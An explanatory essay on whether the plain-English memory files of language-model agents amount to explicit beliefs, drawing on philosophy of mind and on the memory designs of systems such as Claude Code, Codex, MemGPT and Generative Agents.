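# External memory of language model agents as explicit belief

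## What is an explicit belief, and why was it expected in thinking machines?

An explicit belief is one that someone holds by having a separate stored representation of it, such as a sentence. Early researchers in artificial intelligence expected intelligent programs to keep most of their knowledge this way, as sentences that a person could read, add to and correct. That expectation faded as neural networks, whose knowledge can't be read sentence by sentence, came to dominate the field. More recently, developers have begun to give AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps) files and databases for keeping notes in plain English. Those notes look much like the stored sentences that early researchers expected, but deciding whether they are beliefs will take both philosophical argument and experiment.

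Suppose an agent runs errands for an office worker. In March she mentions that her office is on Mill Lane, and the agent writes "The user's office is on Mill Lane" in its notes file. In June she asks it to send a parcel to her office, and the agent reads the note and puts Mill Lane on the label. Few people would deny that the agent had the information once it had read the note. But in April and May the file sat unread on a disk, and the language model had no other trace of the address. Did the agent believe during those months that the office was on Mill Lane, or did it only have a document from which it could find out?

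### Kinds of belief

The same question is easy to answer about a human assistant. She learned the address in March, so she believed it in April, even while she was asleep. Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, which requires neither strong conviction nor reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) classes it as a propositional attitude, a stance towards a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in two languages. If one person believes it and another doubts it, they have different attitudes to the same proposition.

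While the assistant writes the label, her belief about Mill Lane is occurrent, meaning she has it in mind. For the rest of the spring it is a standing belief, one she still holds when she isn't thinking of it. A common picture of the difference treats memory as a warehouse, where the mind stores a representation, takes it out when a task calls for it, and puts it back afterwards.

Storage can't be the whole story, though, because people believe far more than they could plausibly have stored. Daniel Dennett, in *Brainstorms*, a 1978 collection of essays, remarked that his readers all believed that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, and guessed that the thought had never occurred to any of them until he brought it up. It is hard to credit that each of them had worked this out in childhood and filed it away. Philosophers who like the warehouse picture usually respond by dividing beliefs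 in two. An explicit belief has its own stored representation. An implicit belief has none, but the person believes it all the same, perhaps because she could quickly derive it from beliefs that she does have stored. The human assistant explicitly believes that the office is on Mill Lane, and implicitly believes that it is not on the Moon. "Quickly" is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp edge between what she implicitly believes and what she merely could work out. Whether a belief is explicit is a cleaner question, since the representation is either in storage or not. (Social psychologists use "implicit" for attitudes that conflict with the ones people avow, which is a separate matter.)

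Dennett's chess example fits this division badly. A designer of chess programs once told Dennett that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. Yet although the program contained explicit representations, none of them meant "I should get my queen out early". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the program also contained nothing from which that advice quickly follows. The habit arose from the way its other parts worked together. Quick derivation therefore explains the zebra example but not this one. Either the program had no such belief and the designer was speaking loosely, or a belief can exist with no sentence behind it. Which of these seems right depends on what one takes a belief to be.

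### Three views of belief

For Jerry Fodor, whose theory Dennett was attacking with the chess story, a belief is a stored representation available for drawing conclusions and making plans. To believe that the office is on Mill Lane is to have a sentence with that content in one's head, in an innate "language of thought". Philosophers say that such a sentence is in the "belief box", a metaphor for its role and not a place in the brain. Fodor argued for this view from the way thoughts recombine. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the postman can normally also think that the postman chased the dog, as one would expect if thoughts, like sentences, have movable parts. Maps have movable parts too, and some philosophers prefer them as a model. In a review of Fodor's *Psychosemantics*, Dennett (1988) described the position as the view that beliefs are real states with determinate contents and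 causal roles.

Eric Schwitzgebel identifies a belief with a pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that the office is on Mill Lane tends to go there, to give that address when asked, to be surprised if she finds a car park there instead, and to conclude that a burst water main on Mill Lane will make her late. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares beliefs, on such views, to personality traits, since no single item in the head makes a person extraverted. On these views, what happens in the head matters only because it produces the pattern.

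On Dennett's own view, a system has beliefs if an observer who credits it with beliefs and desires, and assumes that it acts sensibly on them, can predict behaviour that would be much harder to predict from its physics or design. He imagined a robot, Ruth, whose inner processes copy those of a woman called Mary, and another robot, Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but works through different computations. Dennett held that Ruth and Sally believe whatever Mary believes, because an observer who attributes those beliefs to them can predict both robots' actions equally well. He accepts that a complicated enough chess machine would have beliefs. Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, applies a similar test to language models. If a model has beliefs, then in a simple decision task the true state of the world should affect its choices only through its beliefs about that state. Strong models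 come close to meeting this condition, and Wilder thinks it is useful, at least for such tasks, to say that they have beliefs.

A language model with no notes might therefore count as a believer on Dennett's view, and perhaps on Schwitzgebel's, but that would not make any of its beliefs explicit. The narrower claim about the notes file is that a particular sentence in it functions as a belief. This claim fits most easily with Fodor's view, although he was talking about sentences in the head. Someone who sides with Schwitzgebel or Dennett can accept only a weaker form, in which the pattern is the belief and the sentence sustains it. But people who hold any of these views would want to know, more or less, whether the agent's behaviour depends on the sentence in the way that behaviour depends on a belief.

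### The knowledge representation hypothesis

Computer scientists had their own version of Fodor's idea, and for a long time they built on it without stating it explicitly. Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) stated it carefully in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, and named it the knowledge representation hypothesis. He thought that most AI researchers had adopted it. The hypothesis is that any intelligent machine will have structural parts that satisfy two conditions.

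Under one clause of the hypothesis, the machine must have parts that outside observers would "naturally take to represent a propositional account" of what the whole machine knows. Under the other, those same parts must "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that displays the knowledge, however observers interpret them. "Formal" here means that the machinery responds to the shapes of the symbols and not to their meaning. Smith's example is a program that people would describe as knowing that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, because of how it answers questions about their habitat and what it assumes about the rest of their lives. If the hypothesis is true, some part of the program can be read as "dinosaurs were warm-blooded", and that same part leads the program to behave as it does.

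The hypothesis has content because it requires a single item to be both readable and effective. Either clause is easy to satisfy alone. Programmers leave comments in their code, English sentences that explain what the code is for, and the computer skips them. A comment reading "bring the queen out early" would be readable but would not affect how the program plays. Dennett's chess program does bring its queen out early, but no part of its workings reads as advice to do so.

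Smith distinguished a strong version, that knowing requires having such representations, from a weak version, that it is possible to build something that knows by having them. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one too. He also warned against assuming that a system can inspect the representations it consists of. When a person thinks about a sunset, at most some component of her mind inspects the representation, and she herself does not. He wrote that there is no more reason to expect her to inspect it than to expect a camera to photograph its own shutter.

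An agent with a notes file does not fit this picture neatly. The agent can open the file, quote it and edit it, much as a person can with a diary. This makes the stored sentences easy to find and study, but it is also a reason to suspect that they are documents the agent consults, and that its beliefs, if it has any, are somewhere else.

### From the advice taker to neural networks

More than twenty years before Smith's thesis, John McCarthy proposed a program that fits the hypothesis. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) describes an "advice taker" that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, deduce their immediate consequences, and carry out an action whenever it deduced an instruction. In McCarthy's example, the premises include at(I, desk) and at(car, home), and the program has to work out how to get to the airport. In *The Advice Taker Revisited*, McCarthy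 (2003) called this the first proposal to use logical languages to represent what an AI system believes.

The program was attractive because people could improve it by telling it things, with hardly any knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy thought this was the right place to start, because he believed a program cannot learn something unless it can be told it. He considered networks of artificial neurons but decided against them. If a checkers-playing machine needed to learn a new, abstract principle of the game, he saw no simple change to a network that would correspond to that principle, though it might take only a sentence or two to state in a language.

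In his 1987 draft *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy sorted programs by how much they use logic. At the lowest level, a machine stores no sentences and its beliefs are implicit in its state, though he thought it often appropriate to credit the machine with beliefs anyway. At the next level, sentences in memory represent the program's beliefs, but the program reaches its conclusions by rules other than ordinary logical inference. An agent with a notes file fits this second level fairly well, with English in place of logical notation. McCarthy argued for sentences on the grounds that whoever supplies a fact need not understand how the receiver works or what it will use the fact for, and this argument applies to the agent's notes too.

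Neural networks, the approach that McCarthy had passed over, won. A neural network consists of many simple units that send numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts these weights. In *The Architecture of Mind*, an essay from the late 1980s, David Rumelhart explained that the units can hold information only very briefly, so anything lasting has to be in the connections. Almost all the knowledge is then implicit in the structure of the device that carries out the task, and the system never formulates a fact and stores it as a declarative sentence. In Smith's terms, the weights play the causal role but are not readable, so a network has no line about dinosaurs that someone could find and correct. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers went further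 and argued that the success of such models as accounts of the human mind would threaten the idea that beliefs exist at all.

### What a revival would require

A language model is a large neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue a text. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. In each call, the model can also use the text in its context window, which has a limited length and which the model does not retain after the call. An agent is a language model together with the software that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser or a file editor, and keeps its records. A store is any collection of text that the software keeps outside the weights and the context window, and an entry is one item in a store, usually a sentence or a short passage. The Mill Lane sentence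 was an entry in a store during April and May. In June the software copied it into the context window, and the model, whose weights had not changed since before March, wrote the label.

This arrangement does nothing for Smith's strong version. The agent in the example knows English, and knows what parcels are and how addresses work, and none of this is in the notes file. McCarthy wanted to put as much as possible into the sentences, including the methods for using them. In an agent, most of the knowledge is on the side of the reader. What the stores could revive is the weak version, and only for the facts that the agent has written down. For an entry to be an explicit belief of the agent, four things would have to hold:

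- The entry is a separate item that people can read as stating the proposition in question. Stores of plain text pass this almost by definition.
- The entry affects what the agent does. If somebody changes "Mill Lane" to "Quarry Road", the parcel should go to Quarry Road, and if somebody deletes the line, an agent with no other source for the address should have to ask. An agent that writes excellent notes and never opens them fails here.
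- The entry has the role of a belief in particular. A novel on the same disk is readable and might well influence what the agent writes, but the agent does not rely on it as a record of fact. Belief normally responds to evidence and combines with other beliefs in reasoning. So a message that the user has moved should lead the agent to revise the entry, along with anything that depended on it, such as a note about where visitors can park.
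- The entry is the agent's belief even while nothing is reading it. Otherwise the agent has at most an occurrent belief, which it forms in June on opening the file. The best-known argument that a written note can meet this condition concerns Otto, an imaginary man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook.

Experiments can largely settle whether an entry meets the second and third conditions, and the answer may differ between entries in the same store. An agent might rely on the line about Mill Lane every week and keep it up to date, while a hundred other entries in the same file have no effect on what the agent does.

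## How does a stored sentence reach an agent's decision?

Before an agent can use "The user's office is on Mill Lane" to address a parcel, something has to write the sentence down, keep it whenever the store is tidied, select it when the parcel comes up, and copy it into the context window. The model then has to read the sentence and use it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) calls the stages before the model reads the sentence "capture", "extract", "consolidate", "store", "retrieve" and "inject", where "inject" means copying an entry into the model's input. If the user changes offices, something also has to revise or delete the entry.

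At each stage, the model may decide what happens through the text it generates, such as a request to open a particular file. Otherwise, fixed code applies a rule that a programmer wrote in advance, such as loading the first 200 lines of a file at the start of every session. Most agents use both methods. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls the first a deliberative policy and the second a prescribed one. It adds a learned kind, in which feedback from earlier tasks shapes how the agent manages its store.

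Whoever decides, retrieval is the only way in. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write an agent's choice of action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

The action at step t, $a_t$, comes from a probability distribution that depends on the model's weights θ, the standing instructions $I$, the agent's current observation $o_t$, and the retrieved text $m_t$. The full store, $M$, affects the action only through the retrieval function, so an entry that isn't retrieved has no influence on that step, however accurate it is. During April and May, the Mill Lane entry was in the store but was never retrieved.

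### Writing and merging

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses two sorts of file. People write the CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions and facts about a project. Claude, the model, writes its own notes in a separate directory. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation lists four kinds of note: facts about the user, feedback from the user, project matters such as deadlines, and places to look for outside information. The model decides what is worth saving and skips anything it could derive from the code. This resembles the distinction between explicit and implicit belief, since the agent stores a deadline that nothing else implies but not the layout of a project it can inspect. The match is loose, because a fact the agent would have to look up is further from being a belief than one it could infer from what it already has.

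OpenAI's *Memories* describes a more automatic arrangement for Codex, the company's programming agent. Users have to switch the feature on. Fixed code then waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, a model extracts useful material from it in the background, and another pass merges the results with those from earlier conversations. The agent doesn't have to decide during a task that a fact is worth noting. *ThinkFlow* (2026) summarises Mem0, a research system that gives the model more to do. The model extracts facts from each turn of a conversation, then chooses whether to insert, modify or remove an entry or to ignore the new information.

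Merging can produce sentences that nobody said. Five notes about deliveries might become "The user prefers morning deliveries to Mill Lane", which leaves out the exceptions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* warns that summarising and resolving conflicts can overwrite earlier records. One precaution is to have code decide whether to accept the model's proposed merge. In *MEMOIR* (2026), a model drafts a single entry to replace a cluster of similar ones, and the software accepts the draft only if two scores clear fixed thresholds and the draft is short enough compared with the originals. If a model acting as judge gives a garbled verdict, the software treats it as a refusal.

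Some agents also write down their own conclusions. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 characters in a simulated town, each with a "memory stream", a running list of observations in plain English. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, fixed code starts a "reflection". The code gives the model the latest 100 records and asks which questions they could answer. It then retrieves entries relevant to those questions and asks the model to infer general insights and cite the records that support them. One such insight was that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The software stored that sentence in the stream with pointers to its evidence, so later reflections could build on a conclusion that had been at most implicit in a list of things Klaus had read and said.

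### Four ways into the context window

The simplest design loads whole files. At the start of each session, Claude Code automatically copies into the model's context the CLAUDE.md files from the folder where the user is working and from every folder above it. Codex treats AGENTS.md files similarly. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it joins the files from the top of the project downwards and stops adding them at a size limit, 32 KiB by default. Because these files load automatically, the agent can't miss one by failing to search for it. However, every line takes up context in every session, including the many sessions to which it is irrelevant. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

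Claude keeps its own notes in a directory that contains an index, MEMORY.md, and topic files with the details. At the start of a session, fixed code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever comes first. A fact written in plain English on line 201 is therefore on disk but not in the model's context when the session starts. Claude Code also strips certain comments from a CLAUDE.md file before loading it, so that people can leave notes for each other without using up the context window. The model sees these comments only if it opens the file directly, so otherwise they don't affect its behaviour.

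The topic files illustrate the next design, in which text stays out of the context window until the model requests it. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers who build their own agents, handles all stored text this way. The model requests a directory listing and receives file names and sizes. It then requests a file, and the developer's software returns the text. Anthropic's software automatically adds an instruction, in capital letters, to view the memory directory before doing anything else, but the model still has to predict from a file's name whether it is worth reading.

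The agent also has to suspect that its memory holds something relevant. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for cases where an agent does not know that the crucial fact is in its archive. In small trials reported in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents almost never used their memory when using it was optional, whereas fixed code gave them the contents of the same store every time.

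*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), an influential early system, divides the work of managing memory between fixed code and the model. It borrows from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do. The context window serves as the fast memory and includes a block of key facts that only the model can edit, by generating commands. When the window is about 70% full, the code inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. At 100%, the code replaces a batch of messages with a summary. The full messages stay in a database that the model can search.

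Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when working from a summary of those sessions and 92.5% when using MemGPT. Much of the gap presumably comes from details the summary left out, so the result supports keeping the full record at least as much as it supports letting the model run the search.

When software searches a database by similarity, the model doesn't have to guess at file names. The software converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on related subjects get lists that point in similar directions. It converts the current request in the same way and looks for entries with a high cosine similarity to it, a measure that reaches 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. A-Mem, another system in *ThinkFlow*'s summary, finds its notes this way. The model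 may have written the entries and may word the query, but the software selects entries by their similarity scores.

Similarity is a poor guide to whether an entry is still true. As Luo and colleagues point out, outdated knowledge often gives no sign of being outdated and can remain highly relevant in meaning. *Generative Agents* offered a partial remedy in 2023 by adding three numbers:

score = recency + importance + relevance

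Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the entry, so it halves roughly every 138 hours. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the software creates the entry. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance is the entry's cosine similarity to the current situation. The software rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

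Suppose the office worker asks the agent to send something to her office. The store contains "The user's office is on Mill Lane", which the agent last retrieved 700 hours ago, and a day-old note, "Everyone has now moved over to Quarry Road". With invented numbers, and without the rescaling, the scores come out as follows:

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
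| Mill Lane, 700 hours | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| Quarry Road, 24 hours | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 2.04 |

The software would pick the old address on similarity alone, because that entry is about the user's office and the newer note doesn't mention one. The combined score picks Quarry Road, but only because the agent hasn't retrieved the old entry for a month. Recency is measured from the last time an entry was retrieved, not from when it was written. If the agent had sent a parcel to Mill Lane yesterday, the old entry would score 2.11 and win, so each use of an outdated address makes the next use more likely. In practice, the software in *Generative Agents* copies as many top-ranked entries into the prompt as fit, so the model might well receive both addresses and have to choose between them.

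The remaining design lets the agent search documents that other people wrote, such as a company's staff directory or a set of legal filings. The search can work the same way as it does for the agent's own notes, as in MemGPT. ChatGPT can draw on a user's files and connected email as well as past conversations, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* as of late October 2026. But unlike its own notes, most of this material is text the agent has never read, let alone accepted. If the staff directory lists the office on Mill Lane, the agent can find that out, but it seems odd to say that the agent believed it all along.

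### Reading, acting and revising

Once an entry is in the context window, the model decides what to do with it, and other text in the window may outweigh it. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a message after the system prompt, the standing instructions that come first in the model's input. Anthropic describes the content as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Retrieval still makes the model's task easier. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare a store to a shopping list, which turns the hard task of recalling what to buy into the easier one of recognising it. An agent with the Mill Lane line in its context only has to recognise that the line applies. Experiments are needed to establish how reliably agents act on such lines.

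Developers who want a guarantee have to bypass the model. In Claude Code they can write a hook, a command that fixed code runs at set points regardless of what the model decides. A hook that blocks all parcels to Mill Lane would certainly change where parcels go, but it wouldn't give the agent any information to reason from.

When the user moves, the entry needs revising. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model requests a replacement by quoting the old text and supplying the new. Anthropic's example changes "Favorite color: blue" to "Favorite color: green". If the quoted text doesn't appear in the file word for word, or appears more than once, Anthropic recommends changing nothing and returning an error. A successful edit changes only that passage, so a note elsewhere about parking on Mill Lane stays as it was unless the model edits it too.

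Claude Code adds the time of writing to files in a standard format, which helps the model judge how old its notes are. It deletes conversation transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until Claude or a person edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the transcript of the conversation that supported it is gone. People also often keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it. Most couldn't say, for example, where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

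ChatGPT now revises its memories in the background instead of during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, reports that the "saved memories" of 2024 relied on strong cues, such as a user asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and tended to become outdated. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, "dreaming", that composes memories from past chats. The 2026 version also accounts for the passage of time, so after the trip it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This is much closer to how belief works than a note that stays the same until someone corrects it, since a person who believes in June that she is flying next month doesn't need to be told in August that the flight has already happened.

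The improvement makes the memory harder to read. The older feature keeps a list of separate items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. OpenAI cautions that the summary users see is high-level and may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. An explicit belief is harder to identify when a background process keeps rewriting the text and the visible version is incomplete.

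Deletion is similarly complicated, because one fact can be stored in several places. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete both the memory and the chat where the information first came up, then remove the information from any files or connected apps that also contain it. The "Don't mention this again" option only reduces future references and leaves the source in place. *MEMOIR* also deliberately retires outdated facts rather than deleting them, and the software can reverse the change. An entry can also drop out of use without anyone deciding to remove it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where an entry's retrieval rank falls so low that the agent can no longer reach it.

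### Belief, skill and instruction

Only some of what an agent stores is a candidate for belief. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides memory into four kinds, and many later writers use this division, known as CoALA. It comes from older AI programs such as Soar, which modelled human memory with separate components. Working memory holds whatever is active for the current decision, including observations, goals and retrieved entries. Episodic memory holds records of past events, semantic memory holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself, and procedural memory holds the means of acting.

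In these terms, "The user's office is on Mill Lane" belongs to semantic memory, which holds the best candidates for standing belief. Once the software copies the sentence into working memory, it becomes a candidate for occurrent belief, unlike the goals that are also there. Episodic records are belief-like in a more limited way. "On 3 March the user said that her office was on Mill Lane" remains true after she moves, so it never becomes a stale entry, one that was true when written but no longer is. But the model can use this record to decide where to send a parcel only if it also assumes that nothing has changed since.

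CoALA counts document collections as semantic memory that the agent can read but not write. That makes sense for engineers, who care about what the agent can look up, but it includes too much as a guide to what the agent believes, as the staff directory example suggests. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues also noted that researchers had paid little attention to modifying and deleting entries, the operations a store of beliefs most needs.

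Procedural memory looks much more like skill. Sumers and colleagues count both the agent's code and the model's weights as procedural memory. The code includes any routines the agent has written for itself. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves such routines in a library and reuses them. A routine can work or fail, but it isn't true or false. Classing the weights as procedural is more debatable, since a language model can answer many factual questions without any external memory. But that classification fits Rumelhart's account of neural networks, in which the weights hold no explicit beliefs.

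Instructions are harder to place because they share files with facts. Anthropic's examples of good lines for a CLAUDE.md file include a command, "Run `npm test` before committing", and a claim that could be false, "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`". OpenAI separates rules from memories by file, advising Codex users to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md and to treat memories as an aid to recall. Identifying which stored sentences express beliefs, however, requires classifying each line.

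An agent's behaviour on an ordinary day may not show whether it treats a stored sentence as an instruction or a belief. "Send the user's parcels to Mill Lane" and "The user's office is on Mill Lane" both lead it to put the same address on the label. If the user's office moves, the second sentence becomes false, and an agent that believed it should change it on learning of the move. The first sentence isn't made false by the move, and the user might have a reason for still wanting her parcels sent to the old building, so a sensible agent would ask her before rewriting it.

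## Why do some philosophers call an agent's text files its beliefs?

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described agents as having files of English sentences that play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their argument there worked equally well whether agents really have beliefs or only behave as if they do. In a companion paper, *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they made the stronger claim that such agents do have beliefs on most leading theories. The best candidate for an agent's belief, they wrote, is a sentence in its memory with the same content.

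Their argument has three premises:

1. The agent stores sentences about what it has observed, what its goals are and what it plans to do.
2. The agent's architecture, meaning the code around the language model, determines how the model processes those sentences when the agent decides what to do. This gives some of them the role of beliefs and others the role of desires.
3. On most leading theories of belief and desire, a system with states in those roles has beliefs and desires.

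The first premise, about how people build agents, is still accurate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example was Smallville, the simulated town in *Generative Agents*. In February 2026, *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates* still listed goals, planning and persistent memory among the things designers often add to a language model.

The second premise matters because wording alone can't make a sentence a belief. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) says that stored sentences count as beliefs or desires because of the roles the architecture gives them. For example, one Smallville resident's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The code passed this goal to the model together with a summary of important events. The agent then invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plan.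 The goal and the record of people's answers were both English text in a file, but the goal set the plan's aim, while the record supplied information about how to achieve it.

The 2023 paper relied heavily on this premise. It started from an earlier estimate that, if people develop artificial general intelligence, there is about a 10% chance they lose control of it with catastrophic results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that building such systems as language agents could cut the figure to about 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions. Much of the reduction came from how easy it is to instruct such agents in English and to read what they believe and plan. This reasoning applies whether or not the beliefs are genuine, but reading the file only makes people safer if the sentences in it actually drive what the agent does.

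### What each theory of belief contributes

Robert Stalnaker's theory, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take first, defines belief and desire together. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Writing Mill Lane on the label is therefore evidence that an agent believes the office is there, but only if the agent wants the parcel to arrive. If it wanted the parcel to go to the wrong place, the same label would suggest that it believed the office was somewhere else. So the argument depends on the agent storing goals as well as facts. The party planner stores both, and its behaviour fits Stalnaker's definition well.

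The party planner also passes Dennett's test and a similar one from Donald Davidson, because an observer who ignored the planner's goal of holding a party would see little connection between its many conversations.

None of this makes the agent's beliefs explicit, since these theories give no special status to its sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple program trained by trial and error could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Such a program might store no sentences.

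Schwitzgebel's version of the dispositional view is harder to satisfy, because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise. If agents have no experiences, on his view they are at most borderline believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that few theories of belief require experience. They add that if advanced aliens made contact, people could plausibly know the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

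Fodor's theory does apply to the sentences themselves. It requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. For example, someone who wants a parcel to arrive, and believes it will arrive only if the label reads "Mill Lane", will tend to write "Mill Lane". The entry about the user's office can be true or false. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a sentence in memory directly shapes what the agent does, and that one can reason about the agent's behaviour from its beliefs and desires. They conclude that these agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

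Fodor's third condition needs more argument than they give it. Everyday psychology also includes generalisations about how beliefs affect one another. For example, someone who learns that the office has moved will stop expecting to park outside the old one. The format of a text file allows the address to change while the parking note stays the same, which would break that generalisation.

The stored sentences could also count as beliefs under David Lewis's functionalism, which collects the platitudes of everyday psychology and looks for whatever states make those platitudes true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect the sentences to qualify because designers built the stores to fit the platitudes. They are less confident about psychofunctionalism, which takes the role of belief from a scientific theory of human cognition. Agents differ so much from people internally that a psychofunctionalist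 might deny that they have beliefs.

Agreement among many theories is therefore weaker support than it seems for a conclusion about explicit belief. The theories can also disagree about particular entries. Suppose that a store contains both "The user's office is on Mill Lane" and a newer note that everyone has moved to Quarry Road, and that the software now always retrieves the newer one. If having a sentence in memory is enough for believing it, the agent believes both that the office is on Mill Lane and that it is on Quarry Road. A dispositional theorist would say that the agent believes the office is on Quarry Road, since it sends parcels there. It would be odd to credit an agent with contradictory beliefs merely because nobody had deleted an old entry, even though people sometimes hold such beliefs.

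### An agent that stores the opposite of its task

An early reader of the 2023 paper objected that English words in an agent's memory store need not have their English meanings. The reader imagined modifying BabyAGI, an agent that works through a list of tasks, so that it stores the opposite of each task and reverses it when retrieving it. If someone asks this agent for a poem about existential risk, the list will read "Do not write a poem about existential risk", and the agent will write the poem.

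The two philosophers accepted the example. They replied that each agent's architecture determines what its stored text does, so someone who knows the architecture can work out how to translate the text. They said they had never meant that stored text always has its ordinary meaning. In this example, the translation is to negate every stored task, so the sentence on the list amounts to a plan to write the poem, which is what the agent does.

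The reply seems right about this agent, although it makes readable files less attractive, because a person who opens the file without knowing about the reversal will be wrong about every task in it. There also have to be limits on what counts as a translation. Given any file and any record of an agent's behaviour, somebody could afterwards list each sentence alongside whatever the agent went on to do. A useful translation has to be fairly simple and work for sentences that nobody has written yet, which rules out such a list but allows "negate everything".

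The reply is harder to defend when the distortion happens inside the language model. The reversal in the modified BabyAGI is a piece of code, so a programmer can find it. But suppose a model tends to read "the user's office" as whichever office came up most recently in the conversation. Nobody could discover this by reading the agent's code, and the model's weights aren't readable either. A programmer would have to change the notes and the conversation and see where the parcels went. Such experiments might still recover some translation that the architecture doesn't reveal.

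### Bradley's objections

In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, Bradley (2025) argued that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have the kind of beliefs and desires that matter for wellbeing. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an online summary of the paper, his target is Fodor's third condition, and he largely sets aside views like Dennett's and Schwitzgebel's because they make it almost trivial that agents have beliefs.

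His behavioural example is John Lin, a Smallville resident whose memory records that he is married. According to OwnYourAI, he finds Lin's conduct towards his wife too stilted and odd to fit a real belief that he is married, and thinks it simpler to regard Lin as a fictional character. The objection has some force, because a belief that one is married should affect much of what one does, and a few appropriate remarks are little evidence of it. However, *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people often ascribe beliefs based on stable patterns of behaviour and revise the ascription when they learn more. A pattern can be stable despite some odd episodes. Smallville also ran on GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, so its stilted dialogue is weak evidence about later agents.

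The comparison with fiction is more troublesome, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated it. They imagine a novelist who works out what each character would do from that character's beliefs and desires. The characters then seem to have states that play the right roles, yet nobody wants to say that they believe anything. Their proposed solution starts from a marionette, whose movements, however complicated, are each explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a thing has mental states of its own only if its behaviour can be explained without appealing to somebody else's mental states about that behaviour. This rules out the novelist's characters. It also rules out companies, because when Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer has filed the papers while thinking about what Microsoft was doing.

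According to OwnYourAI, Bradley objects that this requirement is either false or too strong. People would still have beliefs even if a creator's intentions explained everything they do, so the requirement looks false. If it is true, it may exclude the agents, because their designers wrote their initial beliefs and desires. The second point applies better to Lin's marriage than to the Mill Lane entry. Someone wrote Lin a backstory that included a wife, but no designer chose the address for the office worker's parcels, which the agent learned from her and wrote down.

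The marionette requirement has a further difficulty. In Smallville, the code in effect prompts a language model to say how a person with certain memories and goals would act. If the model has its own mental states, including thoughts about what the character will do, then the model is in the novelist's position and the agent is in the character's. So on this requirement, the case for calling the file the beliefs of a separate agent gets weaker the more of a mind the model has.

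### Blockhead

Bradley's objection from architecture uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. As *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* explains, Block imagined a gigantic table that stores the first few minutes of every likely conversation. Blockhead, a machine that looks up its replies in this table, could pass for human in a text conversation. Most people would deny that it was thinking, so Block concluded that how a machine arrives at its replies also matters.

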